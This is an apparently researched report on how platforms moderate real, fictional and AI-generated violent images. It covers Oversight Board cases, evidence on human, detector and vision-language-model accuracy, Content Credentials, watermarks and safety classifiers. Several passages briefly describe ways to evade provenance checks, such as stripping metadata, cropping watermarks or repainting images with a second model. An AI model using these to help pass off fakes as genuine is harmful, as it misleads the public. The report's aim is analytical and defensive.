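X's *Violent Content* (2025) is more permissive. X bans "gratuitous gore", such as mutilated bodies and exposed organs, but lets users post it behind a content warning if it is associated with a newsworthy event, raises awareness or calls for political action. Families can ask X to remove images of an identifiable person's moment of death, though X may refuse if the public interest is strong enough. Users can post painted or illustrated violence and simulated blood without a warning, but X bans sexual violence "whether real or simulated". It is unclear which of X's rules applies to a photorealistic generated picture of mutilated bodies, because it is neither a painting nor what people normally mean by simulated blood.

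TikTok's published rule is much vaguer. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records it as a ban on extremely graphic, violent or disturbing content. In a report to Singapore's media regulator, TikTok describes a system that helps keep milder material away from under-18s, including graphic violence and gore in "a fictional, documentary, or news context". This system groups real and fictional violence together. TikTok's advertising policy, *Violence and Dangerous Activities*, does depend on whether the events are real, since it forbids ads that display "real war scenes". A studio could presumably still advertise a war film with a staged battle, as long as the ad didn't glorify war. TikTok scheduled new guidelines for September 24, 2026, according to the change log *Community Guidelines* (2026), so the general rule may have changed since.

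### One test for real and fictional gore

Adobe's policy for work that users publish on its services covers graphic gore "whether fictional or not". This includes extensive wounds, mutilated body parts and excessive depictions of dead bodies, with an element of realism. A, B, C and D would therefore all count as graphic gore if the injuries were equally severe. If a user publishes such an image where no controls limit who sees it, Adobe removes it or marks it private or mature.

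But Adobe also makes exceptions for documentary, educational, newsworthy and fine-art images, and says that the situation an image depicts can significantly change its evaluation. Its approach therefore avoids the question of whether an event happened only when nobody defends the image as news. A moderator who grants the newsworthy exception to the press photograph (A) but refuses it to the generated picture posted as news (D) has to find out which one shows a real attack.

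BandLab's *Graphic Violence*, the policy of a music-making platform, treats real and staged violence alike when the victims are animals. It bans depictions of their torture, mutilation or slaughter, "real or staged", but allows some fictional death and gore in artistic work. A common standard is easier to apply on BandLab because it hosts mainly creative work. It would be harder on a platform where people follow wars, since rules lenient enough for horror films would also let any adult watch videos of real executions, and rules strict enough to ban those videos would remove much of the horror genre.

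### Footage of the dead from Iran

In January 2026 Iran's security forces violently suppressed nationwide protests, and from January 8 the authorities cut off the internet. The following month, two Instagram users posted videos of severely injured people, most of them apparently dead. One video showed a hospital in Tehran, and the other showed morgues in Mashhad. Both captions warned viewers about distressing scenes. The user who posted the hospital video said they were a journalist documenting a massacre. The other wanted to help people find their relatives' bodies.

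Meta removed both videos, and the users appealed to the Oversight Board. When the Board brought the appeals to Meta's attention, Meta agreed that it had made a mistake and restored both videos for adults only, behind a warning screen, according to the Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran*. Meta explained that the captions showed the users were raising awareness and that the bodies were in bags in a medical setting.

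Both reasons already applied when Meta first removed the videos. The captions were in Farsi, so a moderator who couldn't read them might have missed the first reason, but anyone could see the body bags. Meta's rules would never have led to the removal of a film scene set in the same morgue, however gruesome. Only footage of the real dead needed an exception, and the people who filmed it lost their posts because nobody applied the exception in time.

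The medical exception is a strange one to rely on here. Meta's example of a medical context is an image of professionals performing surgery, whereas these people were in a morgue because someone had killed them. If their families had laid the bodies out in a courtyard, the users would have had to rely on the allowance for raising awareness. That allowance is less reliable, because Meta states it as a general principle and leaves moderators to judge each post.

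Two cases can't show how often Meta makes this mistake. The Board publishes such summary decisions only when Meta has already admitted an error, and they set no precedent. But one mistake can do a lot of harm. A family searching for a body in February couldn't wait for an appeal to reach the Board. The Iranian blackout also limited how much footage got out, so each video mattered more. The most gruesome videos may be the most useful evidence, as with the Syrian recordings that YouTube deleted in 2017.

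Platforms can also mistake discussing violence for promoting it. In spring 2026 TikTok removed a video in which a fact-checker explained how to avoid misinformation about the conflict in the Middle East, and rejected the appeal. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that TikTok had classed the video as "violent and criminal behaviour".

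### A generated attack on Haifa

The Board had already ruled on generated war footage in March 2026. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted a video of ruined buildings and smoke, with text claiming it was live from Haifa, Israel. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video got more than 700,000 views. The news agency Agence France-Presse had identified a very similar video from TikTok as AI-generated. Six users reported the Facebook post nine times in total, but no moderator looked at it. Meta's software also sent it to outside fact-checkers, who had more posts than they could review and never got to it.

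The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* concludes that Meta should have labelled the video but didn't have to remove it. Meta removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. The Board thought the video probably added to people's distress, but saw no sign that it would lead to attacks. It also held that preventing people from being misled doesn't by itself justify restricting speech.

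Meta has three labels for digitally made or altered media. It adds "AI Info" automatically to still images if it detects the metadata that many image generators embed, but for video and audio it relies on users to disclose that they used AI. "High Risk" is for digitally made or altered media that could seriously deceive the public about an important matter, and "High Risk AI" is for such media with reliable signs of AI. Only Meta's in-house policy staff can apply the High Risk labels. None of the three labels reduces how widely Meta shows a post, though users who try to share a labelled post may see a pop-up. Some Oversight Board members wanted Meta to also recommend such posts less.

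Meta's High Risk label doesn't require AI. In November 2025 the Oversight Board said in *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* that a manipulated video about a political crisis in the Philippines should have carried it. But the label does require some digital creation or alteration, so an unedited photograph of another war (E) can't get one, even if its caption deceives just as many people. Outside the United States, fact-checkers might still rate the photograph false, which can lead Meta to show it to fewer people. X's policy on inauthentic media, quoted in PiunikaWeb's *X launches manipulated media labels* (2025), is broader on this point because it also covers media that people post out of context.

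A generated still image can avoid Meta's rules more easily than a video. Meta requires users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic audio that they made or altered digitally, but the rule the Board quotes doesn't mention still images. If someone removes the metadata from the generated picture of the ward and posts it as news, it will probably get no label unless Meta's policy staff notice it.

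That is unlikely to happen quickly. Meta's staff reviewed the Haifa video only after the Board had chosen the case, and then decided it was too late for a label to be useful. When the Board asked about the page that posted the video, Meta investigated and found that its administrators had broken rules on false identity and on artificially boosting engagement. Meta disabled their accounts, which also removed the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money from viewers. This suggests that acting against the accounts that produce fakes may work better than judging each fake, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how shocking a picture is.

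On March 3, 2026, a few days after the strikes on Iran began, X tried to remove the financial motive for posting AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they are AI-generated. It announced that creators who did so would lose their share of its revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* calls this X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI. But the rule affects only people whom X pays, and a government's propagandists presumably don't need the money. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) points out that paid creators can still share the videos.

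TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-made content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *TikTok sets policy for AI-generated content ahead of Israel's Knesset elections*. It also bans some content even when it is labelled. In a statement in Briefly's *TikTok Updates Community Guidelines to Address AI Misinformation*, TikTok prohibits AI-generated content that misleads people about matters of public importance or harms individuals. Under the companies' written rules, TikTok would therefore remove a video like the one of Haifa, while Meta would only label it.

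The Haifa video showed buildings rather than bodies, so the Board didn't have to say whether Meta should treat generated corpses as real ones. The Board's reasoning suggests that Meta should judge separately how disturbing such a picture is and whether it deceives people. A generated picture of a massacre might then need both a warning screen and a High Risk AI label.

### Deepfakes of real people

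The Board is much stricter if a generated image sexualises a real person. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A friend reported that the video impersonated the woman without her consent. The woman had already closed her own account. Meta limited the video to adults but left it up because, without a report from her, it had no indication that she was "a real person".

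In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), the Oversight Board overturned that decision and treated AI-generated impersonation as non-consensual by default. The Board thought a label wouldn't undo this kind of harm, a view it had also taken in two 2024 cases about explicit generated images of female public figures. It also thought an age limit wouldn't stop the video from spreading.

This presumption moves the burden from the woman to the person who posts the video. That seems right, since she may not know that the video exists. It will sometimes lead Meta to remove an image that someone agreed to, which the Board accepts. Meta had objected that if strangers could report on a person's behalf, some would make false claims about images that adults had chosen to share. The Board's answer is to let users name trusted friends or relatives who can report for them. That wouldn't have helped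 a woman who had already left Instagram, unless she had named someone before leaving. Some Board members wanted to let people who recognise her report the video too.

The presumption also doesn't include a way for moderators to tell whether a generated woman resembles a real person. The Board suggests looking at captions, comments and reports. If these offer no clues and the user has disclosed the use of AI, Meta may conclude that the woman is invented. A user who generates an image of a real woman, leaves out her name and adds an AI label might therefore escape the rule, at least until somebody recognises her.

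Meta's rule on intimate images was clearly written for images taken with a camera. One condition is that the image comes from a private setting, but a generated video wasn't filmed anywhere. The Board got around this by finding that the video seemed to come from a private setting. In 2024 it had suggested a simpler solution, which was for Meta to drop the condition for images with signs of AI or other manipulation.

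The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes a realistic video, posted on Facebook, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The councillor reported it, but no human reviewed the report. In September 2026 a majority of the Board found that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. The Board ordered its removal on that ground, which had little to do with AI. A minority thought that the video attacked the councillor's supposed views rather than refugees, and that political speech deserved more protection.

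Oddly, the removal protects refugees rather than the woman whose face and voice somebody used. An actor impersonating her could have broken the hate speech rule with the same words. If the fake had made her say something equally damaging to her career but not hateful, most of the Board would have left it up with a High Risk AI label. Meta's harassment rules wouldn't have helped her, because they give public figures less protection. The right to digital self-representation that De Ruiter argues for would cover her, but it would also threaten satire of powerful politicians. As a local councillor, she is somewhere between them and a private person.

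The Board also split over labels. One minority thought "High Risk AI" was too heavy and preferred "AI Info". Another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta seldom applies its labels. That argument is hard to dismiss, since a label can't replace removal if Meta doesn't apply it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner the same day.

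### Why restrict real violence more?

The best reason to restrict images of real violence more strictly is that real people may suffer if others see them. A real death may leave behind a family, who can ask Meta or X to take down a picture of it. Removing an attacker's own footage also denies him an audience.

Viewers' distress is a weaker reason to treat real and fictional violence differently, since believing that violence is fake seems to reduce distress only modestly. That could justify a milder warning for film gore, but it hardly justifies Meta's decision to put a warning on a real stabbing and none on a photorealistic fictional one. Someone scrolling through a feed may also see the fictional stabbing before any sign that it is fiction.

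Real violence also has a stronger claim to an exception, because a recording can be evidence and can tell the public what happened. Fiction rarely needs an exception because platforms restrict it so little. But the strict rule applies by default, and a recording gets the exception only if the witness adds the right context and a moderator reads and believes it. For some educational uploads, YouTube requires the context to be in the video's images or sound, which is hard for someone who has just filmed an air strike.

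Dishonest users can supply the context too. Someone who collects execution videos can write that he is raising awareness, or claim that a real killing comes from a film. The person who posts version D can ask for the newsworthy exception, though the picture contains no news. A moderator can decide from how an image looks whether it needs a warning screen, but she needs some idea of whether the event happened to properly grant an exception for evidence. She will turn away genuine witnesses if she demands proof and let in fakes if she accepts every caption. The least bad choice seems to be keeping a plausible recording behind a warning while someone checks it. The platform can still label a fake later, but if it deletes a real video, the witness may have no other copy.

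## How reliably can people, detectors and metadata show where an image came from?

Keeping a plausible recording behind a warning while someone checks it helps only if the check works. People can learn something about an image's origin by looking closely, running a detector or reading the file's metadata. To learn whether the event shown happened, they have to compare the image with other evidence.

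### Judging by eye

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures of men and women into real and AI-generated. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Pavão deliberately made the test hard by using the image generator Midjourney to make several pictures from each real photograph's caption and keeping only the most realistic ones. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 87% across the 120 images.

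How well people spot fakes depends heavily on whether researchers pick the most convincing ones. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues collected answers from 50,444 people, who in the main part of the experiment correctly identified about three quarters of both the generated images and the photographs. These researchers had also hand-picked their fakes, keeping 450 out of more than 3,000. They then generated 482 new pictures from 39 of their prompts and used all of them. The hand-picked pictures were harder to spot than 84% of the new ones.

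Pavão's 54% therefore describes how people do against a forger who tries several times and posts the best attempt. That fits someone who wants a generated hospital ward to pass for news (version D), but people would probably do better on a random sample of generated pictures.

The newest generators can produce convincing fakes with less human selection. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 people on the kind of photograph that turns up in consumer disputes, such as a dented car or spoiled food. They used the first picture that each of six generators produced. People spotted 93% of the fakes from the easiest generator to detect, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, no better than guessing.

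The same people also rejected 36% of the genuine photographs. They did worst on receipts, calling about half of the real ones synthetic, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. Real scenes often contain details that look like mistakes to someone searching for them, such as the garbled English on Saeed Ismail's blanket.

These percentages don't form a trend. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a study of 1,667 adults for comparison. In that study, people judged 85% of portraits correctly, even though the fakes came from generators available in July 2025. They had practised on four examples with feedback, and all the real faces came from one collection of photographs, which may have made the task easier. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties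 to 66% among those in their sixties.

People seem to spot generated images better when they look for longer. Kamali and colleagues varied the viewing time at random, and people caught 72% of the generated images after one second and 82% after twenty. In Tan's experiment the slowest answers were the least accurate, but people chose their own pace and presumably spent longer on the hardest pictures. Training can also help. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a 30-minute session improved the judgments of analysts working for the US government in 2024. The session covered patterns in 50 generated images and seven real ones, but newer generators may no longer produce some of those patterns.

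### What detectors look for

A detector of generated images is a classifier trained on pictures whose origin is known. Typically, a neural network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the network until the lists for generated pictures and photographs fall on different sides of a boundary. The detector then scores each new picture and compares the score with an adjustable threshold, as an image safety classifier does.

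The differences that help identify a generated image can be invisible. Many generators compose a picture in compressed form and then decode it into pixels, which can leave faint, regular traces. But one generator's traces may be missing from another's images, and saving an image at lower quality can remove them. In tests described in *Déjà VAE* (2026), trained detectors' scores fell by 19 to 27 points when an image was slightly blurred, or resized once and saved again as a JPEG. Ordinary sharing on social media alters images in similar ways.

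A detector can do well on one set of images and poorly on another. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 600 generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as supposed evidence for news claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes a system catches and the share of photographs it accepts as genuine, so guessing scores 50%. One detector, PE-518, averaged 95% on eight older tests but scored 61% on this one. The best of the ten specialised visual detectors, B-Free, scored 67%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose vision-language model, scored highest of the 24 systems, at 79%. It caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the photographs.

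Compression can't be the whole explanation, because PE-518 scored 91% on an older test of images that had passed through platforms or been photographed off a screen. The new collection also contains small edits to real photographs. Yu and colleagues had the originals for 20 of these, and in 17 cases most systems classified both versions as real. In one, somebody had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems classified the original as real and flagged the edit, and an edit of that size could also remove a rifle from beside a body.

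Detectors also become less reliable over time. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested six on images from X posts that users had flagged as misleading. One, RINE, caught 75% of the generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Across the whole period, the six detectors mistook between 15% and 31% of the real photographs for AI-generated images. Those rates are much higher than Gemini's in the newer test, but part of the gap may come from errors in the labels, which the researchers assigned mostly by software. A manual check found that about one in eleven labels for AI-generated images was wrong.

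Running several models on the same image is of limited help because they often miss the same fakes. Each of the four vision-language models that Tan and colleagues tested missed a little over half of the fakes on average. If their mistakes had been independent, all four would have missed the same fake about 10% of the time, but they did so 39% of the time. People tend to make different mistakes from the models, so pairing a person with a model works better than pairing two models. Still, most of the people and most of the models were wrong on 15% of the images.

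### Can we trust a model's reasons?

A vision-language model can give a written explanation with its verdict, unlike a detector that outputs only a score such as 0.93. Kim and colleagues tested 19 of these models on the portraits that people had judged. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.8% right, clearly more than people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait but labelled 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, mislabelled more than two thirds of the real ones. Changing the four labelled examples given to the models beforehand changed their answers on about a quarter of the images, though some of that was random variation between runs.

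The models' reasons depended mostly on their verdicts. Models that labelled a portrait "AI" tended to mention over-smooth skin, even when the portrait was a photograph, and those that labelled it "real" tended to call it natural. The reasons were still somewhat informative, because "AI" verdicts that mentioned smoothness were right about 12 percentage points more often than those that didn't. But a moderator who reads about over-smooth skin and then sees it in the picture hasn't confirmed that the picture is AI-generated.

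In Tan's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 justified 96% of its "real" verdicts with stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible flaws. All four models classified a generated picture of burnt toast with freshly diced tomatoes as real. One human participant judged it fake, reasoning that nobody would serve the two together.

A reason is more useful if it states a fact that someone can look up. Yu and colleagues showed the models a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. The response from Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, cited the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the picture because the light and terrain were consistent with a real fire. Relying on known facts is less reliable for breaking news. A model may have no information about a strike that happened this morning, and an unprecedented event seems implausible even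 when it is real.

General-purpose models also rely on what surrounds a picture. In 12 of the posts, cropping to the picture alone removed both a mark of AI generation and the text making the claim, and the share of fakes these models caught fell by an average of 45 percentage points. Someone who crops the watermark out of an AI-generated image of a massacre and reposts it without a caption removes much of the evidence these models use.

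It is unclear how well people would resist a detector's mistakes. In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, Farooq and de Vreese (2025) let 292 people in the UK revise their judgments of images after seeing a detector's verdict. The image's apparent realism and people's initial confidence predicted whether they relied on the verdict. But the researchers had picked a detector that was right about every image, so the study didn't test whether people would overrule a wrong verdict.

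### How Content Credentials work

Instead of inferring an image's origin from its pixels, a camera or program can record the origin when it makes the file. *Content Credentials* are signed metadata that do this under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. For the press photograph of the bombed ward (version A), they would work like this:

1. The camera writes a list of statements about the picture, called a manifest, which might include the camera model and the time.
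2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that would almost certainly come out different if anyone changed the picture, and puts the hash in the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the matching public key to a known organisation, such as the camera's maker.
4. The manifest travels inside the image file. If an editor crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed manifest that records the crop and refers back to the earlier one.
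5. A checking program computes the hash again, tests the signature with the public key and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones. If someone has changed the pixels without recording it, the hashes don't match.

An AI image generator can sign its output in the same way, with a statement that a model made the picture.

A checker can detect changes to this metadata, but anyone can remove it completely, so it is too strong to call it tamperproof, as a report in the AI Incident Database does. A screenshot of the photograph, for example, is a new file with no manifest. According to the same report, the system is also voluntary and is useless if platforms don't support it.

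A *watermark* is a signal in the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID, for example, makes changes that people can't see but Google's software can detect. A watermark normally carries much less information than a credential. It can show that a certain company's AI made or altered the picture, but not who edited the file or when.

Several companies now let the public check for their watermarks, and the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, compared their tools. The tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each cover only content from the company's own AI products. Google's failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image, and a Reuters analysis in July found that Meta's missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Tan and colleagues describe how people can deliberately get around watermarks by having a second AI model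 on their own computer lightly repaint the picture. People can also run freely available generators that never add a watermark, whatever the law requires of companies.

A positive result can mislead too. SynthID also marks pictures that people have altered with Google's AI, so a genuine photograph of a massacre could carry the watermark because someone used AI to sharpen it. The watermark would be a good reason to look for the original, but it wouldn't show that nobody died.

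### Signals that get lost on the way

Even when an honest user posts a picture with its signals intact, platforms often don't tell viewers where it came from. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 169. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

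Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images |

All of them except Instagram had improved. Some failures came from companies using different kinds of metadata. Meta's generator used a property defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, instead of Content Credentials. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. These audits probably overstate how often platforms recognise deceptive images, because the auditors weren't trying to hide anything.

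On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that realistic AI-generated images, video and audio must carry a label, and that it will limit the reach of any such content it detects without one, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. The new rule covers still images, which Meta's earlier disclosure rule left out. Users can ask for a review if they think Meta has made a mistake. Meta has to detect unlabeled content before it can limit its reach, so the rule will work only as well as the signals and detectors Meta uses.

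### What a credential can prove

A missing credential doesn't show whether a picture is real. Most cameras and phones in use don't sign their pictures, and messaging apps and screenshots remove the metadata from signed pictures. A witness may also delete the metadata for fear that it could help the police find her. If platforms treated unsigned pictures as suspect, they would favour news agencies with new cameras over people with old phones, who are often the only ones present at an atrocity.

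A valid credential shows that a particular organisation's key signed certain statements about the file and that nobody has changed the file since without leaving a record. It doesn't show that the caption is true. The photograph of another war posted as this one (version E) could have a valid credential. If the credential included the date, a careful viewer might notice that the picture was older than the war, but someone who wanted to deceive people would remove the credential.

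The statements in a valid credential can also mislead. A camera will sign a still of actors in a film, or a photograph of a generated picture on a high-quality screen. Editing software can sign a generated picture without recording that AI made it. The same file may then contain a valid credential attributing the picture to a human and a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Someone who checked only one of them could be confident in the wrong answer.

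### When one flag in three is wrong

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of the images uploaded to a platform are generated and the rest are photographs. A detector catches 90% of the generated images and wrongly flags 5% of the photographs. Out of 1,000 uploads, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Photographs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
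| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged images, 45, or one in three, are photographs. Bayes' rule gives the same result: (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 1/3. The share is this high, even though the detector wrongly flags only 5% of photographs, because there are nine times as many photographs as generated images.

The share of flagged images that are real depends heavily on where the images come from. If half of the uploads were generated, only about 5% of the flagged images would be photographs. But if a human rights archive ran the same detector on footage from trusted witnesses, and only 1% of it was generated, about 85% of what the detector flagged would be real. Many actual detectors are worse than this illustrative one. In the test by Chrysidis and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini caught 55% of the generated images and wrongly flagged 15% of the photographs. At those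 rates, with 10% of uploads generated, about 71% of the flagged images would be photographs.

False alarms could be even more frequent for footage of atrocities. A detector's error rate is an average over the photographs in some test, but videos of killings are often dark, shaky and degraded by repeated forwarding, and they show things that rarely appear in ordinary photographs. A platform that deleted everything its detector flagged might therefore destroy genuine evidence along with the fakes, and the killers could cite the flag as proof that the footage was fake, another form of the liar's dividend. It would be much safer to use the flag to decide which images a person should examine first.

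A second detector doesn't solve this problem if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The best additional check is evidence that doesn't depend on the pixels' texture.

### Checking the event

In July 2018 a video appeared online of Cameroonian soldiers leading away two women and two young children and shooting them. Cameroon's government dismissed it as fake. Journalists at BBC Africa Eye, working with outside researchers, matched the mountain ridge in the background to a spot near the village of Zelevet, in the far north of the country. Satellite images showed when the buildings in the video were standing, which narrowed the year. They worked out the angle of the sun from the soldiers' shadows, which dated the killings to between March 20 and April 5, 2015. In 2020 a Cameroonian military court convicted several soldiers.

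This is *open-source investigation*, so called because it relies on material anyone can obtain. An investigator usually begins by searching for earlier copies of the image, since a picture that was online two years ago can't show yesterday's attack. She then tries to work out the location from landmarks, signs and terrain, and the time from shadows, weather and construction work. She also looks for other footage of the same moment. If two people filmed an explosion from different streets, the smoke, the damage and the order of events should match.

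People without special training can sometimes check an image's stated origin. Chrysidis and colleagues reproduce a note from X in which users compared an AI-generated image with satellite imagery and showed that the building in it didn't match the stated location. This check didn't depend on flaws in the picture's texture, so a better generator wouldn't have helped the forger unless it also got the building right.

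Investigators can also deal with version E, which a detector of generated images would correctly identify as a photograph. Cases like it are common. Chrysidis and colleagues studied about 66,000 cases in which X users wrote notes about misleading images. They classed 60% as genuine images with misleading captions or context, 23% as edited and 16% as AI-generated, so even a perfect detector of generated images would have missed most of them. Those shares depend on what users notice and report, and the AI-generated share is growing.

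Here is what the different methods could establish about the six hospital pictures, if each worked as well as it possibly could:

| Version | Detector | Complete and honest credential | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Press photograph | Not generated | Camera, time and edits | The place, date and damage match the attack |
| B. Film still | Not generated | Camera and edits | Which film it comes from |
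| C. Generated art for a novel | Generated | AI model | Which novel it illustrates |
| D. The same picture posted as news | Generated | AI model | No such attack happened at that place and time |
| E. Photograph of another war | Not generated | Camera, and perhaps a date before this war | An earlier copy, or a different location |
| F. Generated picture built from testimony | Generated | AI model | Whether other evidence supports the survivors |

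Investigations are slow, and some images contain few clues. A picture taken inside a hospital ward shows no outdoor landmarks, so an investigator might have to match the floor tiles and windows to older photographs of the hospital, then compare the damage with pictures taken outside. Matching tiles don't prove that the image is authentic, because a forger could have started from a real photograph of the ward. A lack of other footage doesn't prove that an attack was invented either, especially during an internet blackout like the one in Iran.

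An investigation can also confirm that an event happened even when the picture of it is fake. A detector could at best have shown that the video of the Evin prison strike was generated, and someone who stopped there might have concluded that there had been no strike.

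## How do image safety classifiers handle real and generated pictures?

Investigators can check only a tiny share of what people post, so large platforms increasingly use safety classifiers to make the first judgment about whether an image is harmful. Older classifiers take only the image as input, while newer ones can also take a written policy and sometimes the text of the post. The added context might let them treat a photograph of a massacre differently from a still from a film about one, but researchers have hardly begun to test whether it does.

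### From a picture to a score

The older kind of classifier has two parts. The first is an *encoder*, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, as a detector of generated images does. Pictures with similar content get similar lists. Many classifiers use an encoder called CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. The second part is a small trained layer, or *head*. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score:

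score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers from the encoder, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by training the head on pictures that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

The formula doesn't include the caption, so better training can't teach a classifier to distinguish the novel's illustration (C) from the same file posted as news (D). Suppose people post the picture ten times, seven as fiction and three as news, and only the news posts should be removed. The most accurate score a classifier could learn is 0.3 for all ten posts, so any threshold would remove all of them or none. The press photograph (A) and the film still (B) are different files, so they can get different scores, but only because of visible differences that makers of realistic films try to avoid.

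Commercial classifiers can have dozens of heads, each for a specific kind of content. Hive, whose classifier the social network Bluesky uses, has separate heads for guns, blood and corpses, among other things. According to Hive's *Visual Moderation*, its class for photographs of dead bodies includes bodies played by actors with make-up and effects in films and television. Drawings, cartoons and video games go into a different class. A and B therefore belong in the same class and a cartoon of the same ward belongs in another, so the classes depend on how an image looks rather than on whether the event happened.

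Hive's definitions exclude some staged deaths, such as those in a theatre production, but Hive warns that the classifier will probably flag them anyway if the fake blood is convincing. A definition can depend on whether the event was real, but the classifier's only input is the picture. Another head, described in Hive's *Class Descriptions*, sorts images into natural, animated and hybrid. "Computer-generated designs" count as animated, but a photorealistic generated image of a ward looks just like the photographs that count as natural, so it is unclear which class it belongs in.

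Bluesky uses fixed rules to convert Hive's scores into its own labels, as Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* A high enough score for heavy bleeding, a corpse or a hanging produces the label "graphic-media". All six ward pictures would probably get this label if the bodies were clearly dead. The label is a reasonable basis for a warning, because someone who doesn't want to see corpses may not want to see convincing fakes either. But it would be a poor basis for removal, because the score doesn't measure A's value as evidence or the deception in D.

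### Testing classifiers on both kinds of picture

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) was the first large comparison of how classifiers handle generated images and other images. The researchers took 11 categories of unsafe content from an OpenAI policy, including violence, hate and self-harm, and turned them into 158 search terms. They used these to collect 12,932 images, 5,815 from LAION-5B (a huge dataset of images and captions from web pages) and 7,117 from Lexica (an online gallery of generated images).

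Two of the researchers independently labelled each image safe, unsafe or not applicable, and a third helped settle disagreements. The two agreed only moderately, even though the question was just whether a picture was safe. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means that they always agree. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.47 means that they agreed about 68% of the time. The researchers set aside 2,786 images as not applicable, many of them blurry or full of unreadable text, and tested eight classifiers on the rest.

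They measured performance with the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a classifier needs both to score well. For example, a classifier with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.64.

| Classifier | What it learned from | Category | F1 on web images | F1 on generated images |
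|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | Real-world images | Violence | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real-world images | Sexual | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | Real-world images | Sexual | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | Violence | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | Sexual | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4V, a vision-language model | General training | Violence | 0.77 | 0.71 |

In these categories, classifiers generally did best on the kind of image they were trained on. Q16 was one exception, scoring 0.84 on shocking generated images but 0.63 on shocking images from the web.

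Many of the generated images that classifiers missed were in an artistic style or were grids of several smaller pictures. To test whether the style caused the misses, Qu and colleagues took violent and sexual pictures that classifiers had labeled correctly and used an image model to make them look more and more like oil paintings. The classifiers labeled the pictures safe more often as the effect got stronger.

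Whether that is a mistake depends on the policy. The researchers judged pictures by their content regardless of style, but acknowledged that it is an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in artistic form. Someone who thinks an oil painting of a stabbing needs no warning would count some of these errors as correct answers. The gap may have narrowed since, because most of the Lexica images came from early versions of one generator, Stable Diffusion, and newer generators make pictures that look much more like photographs.

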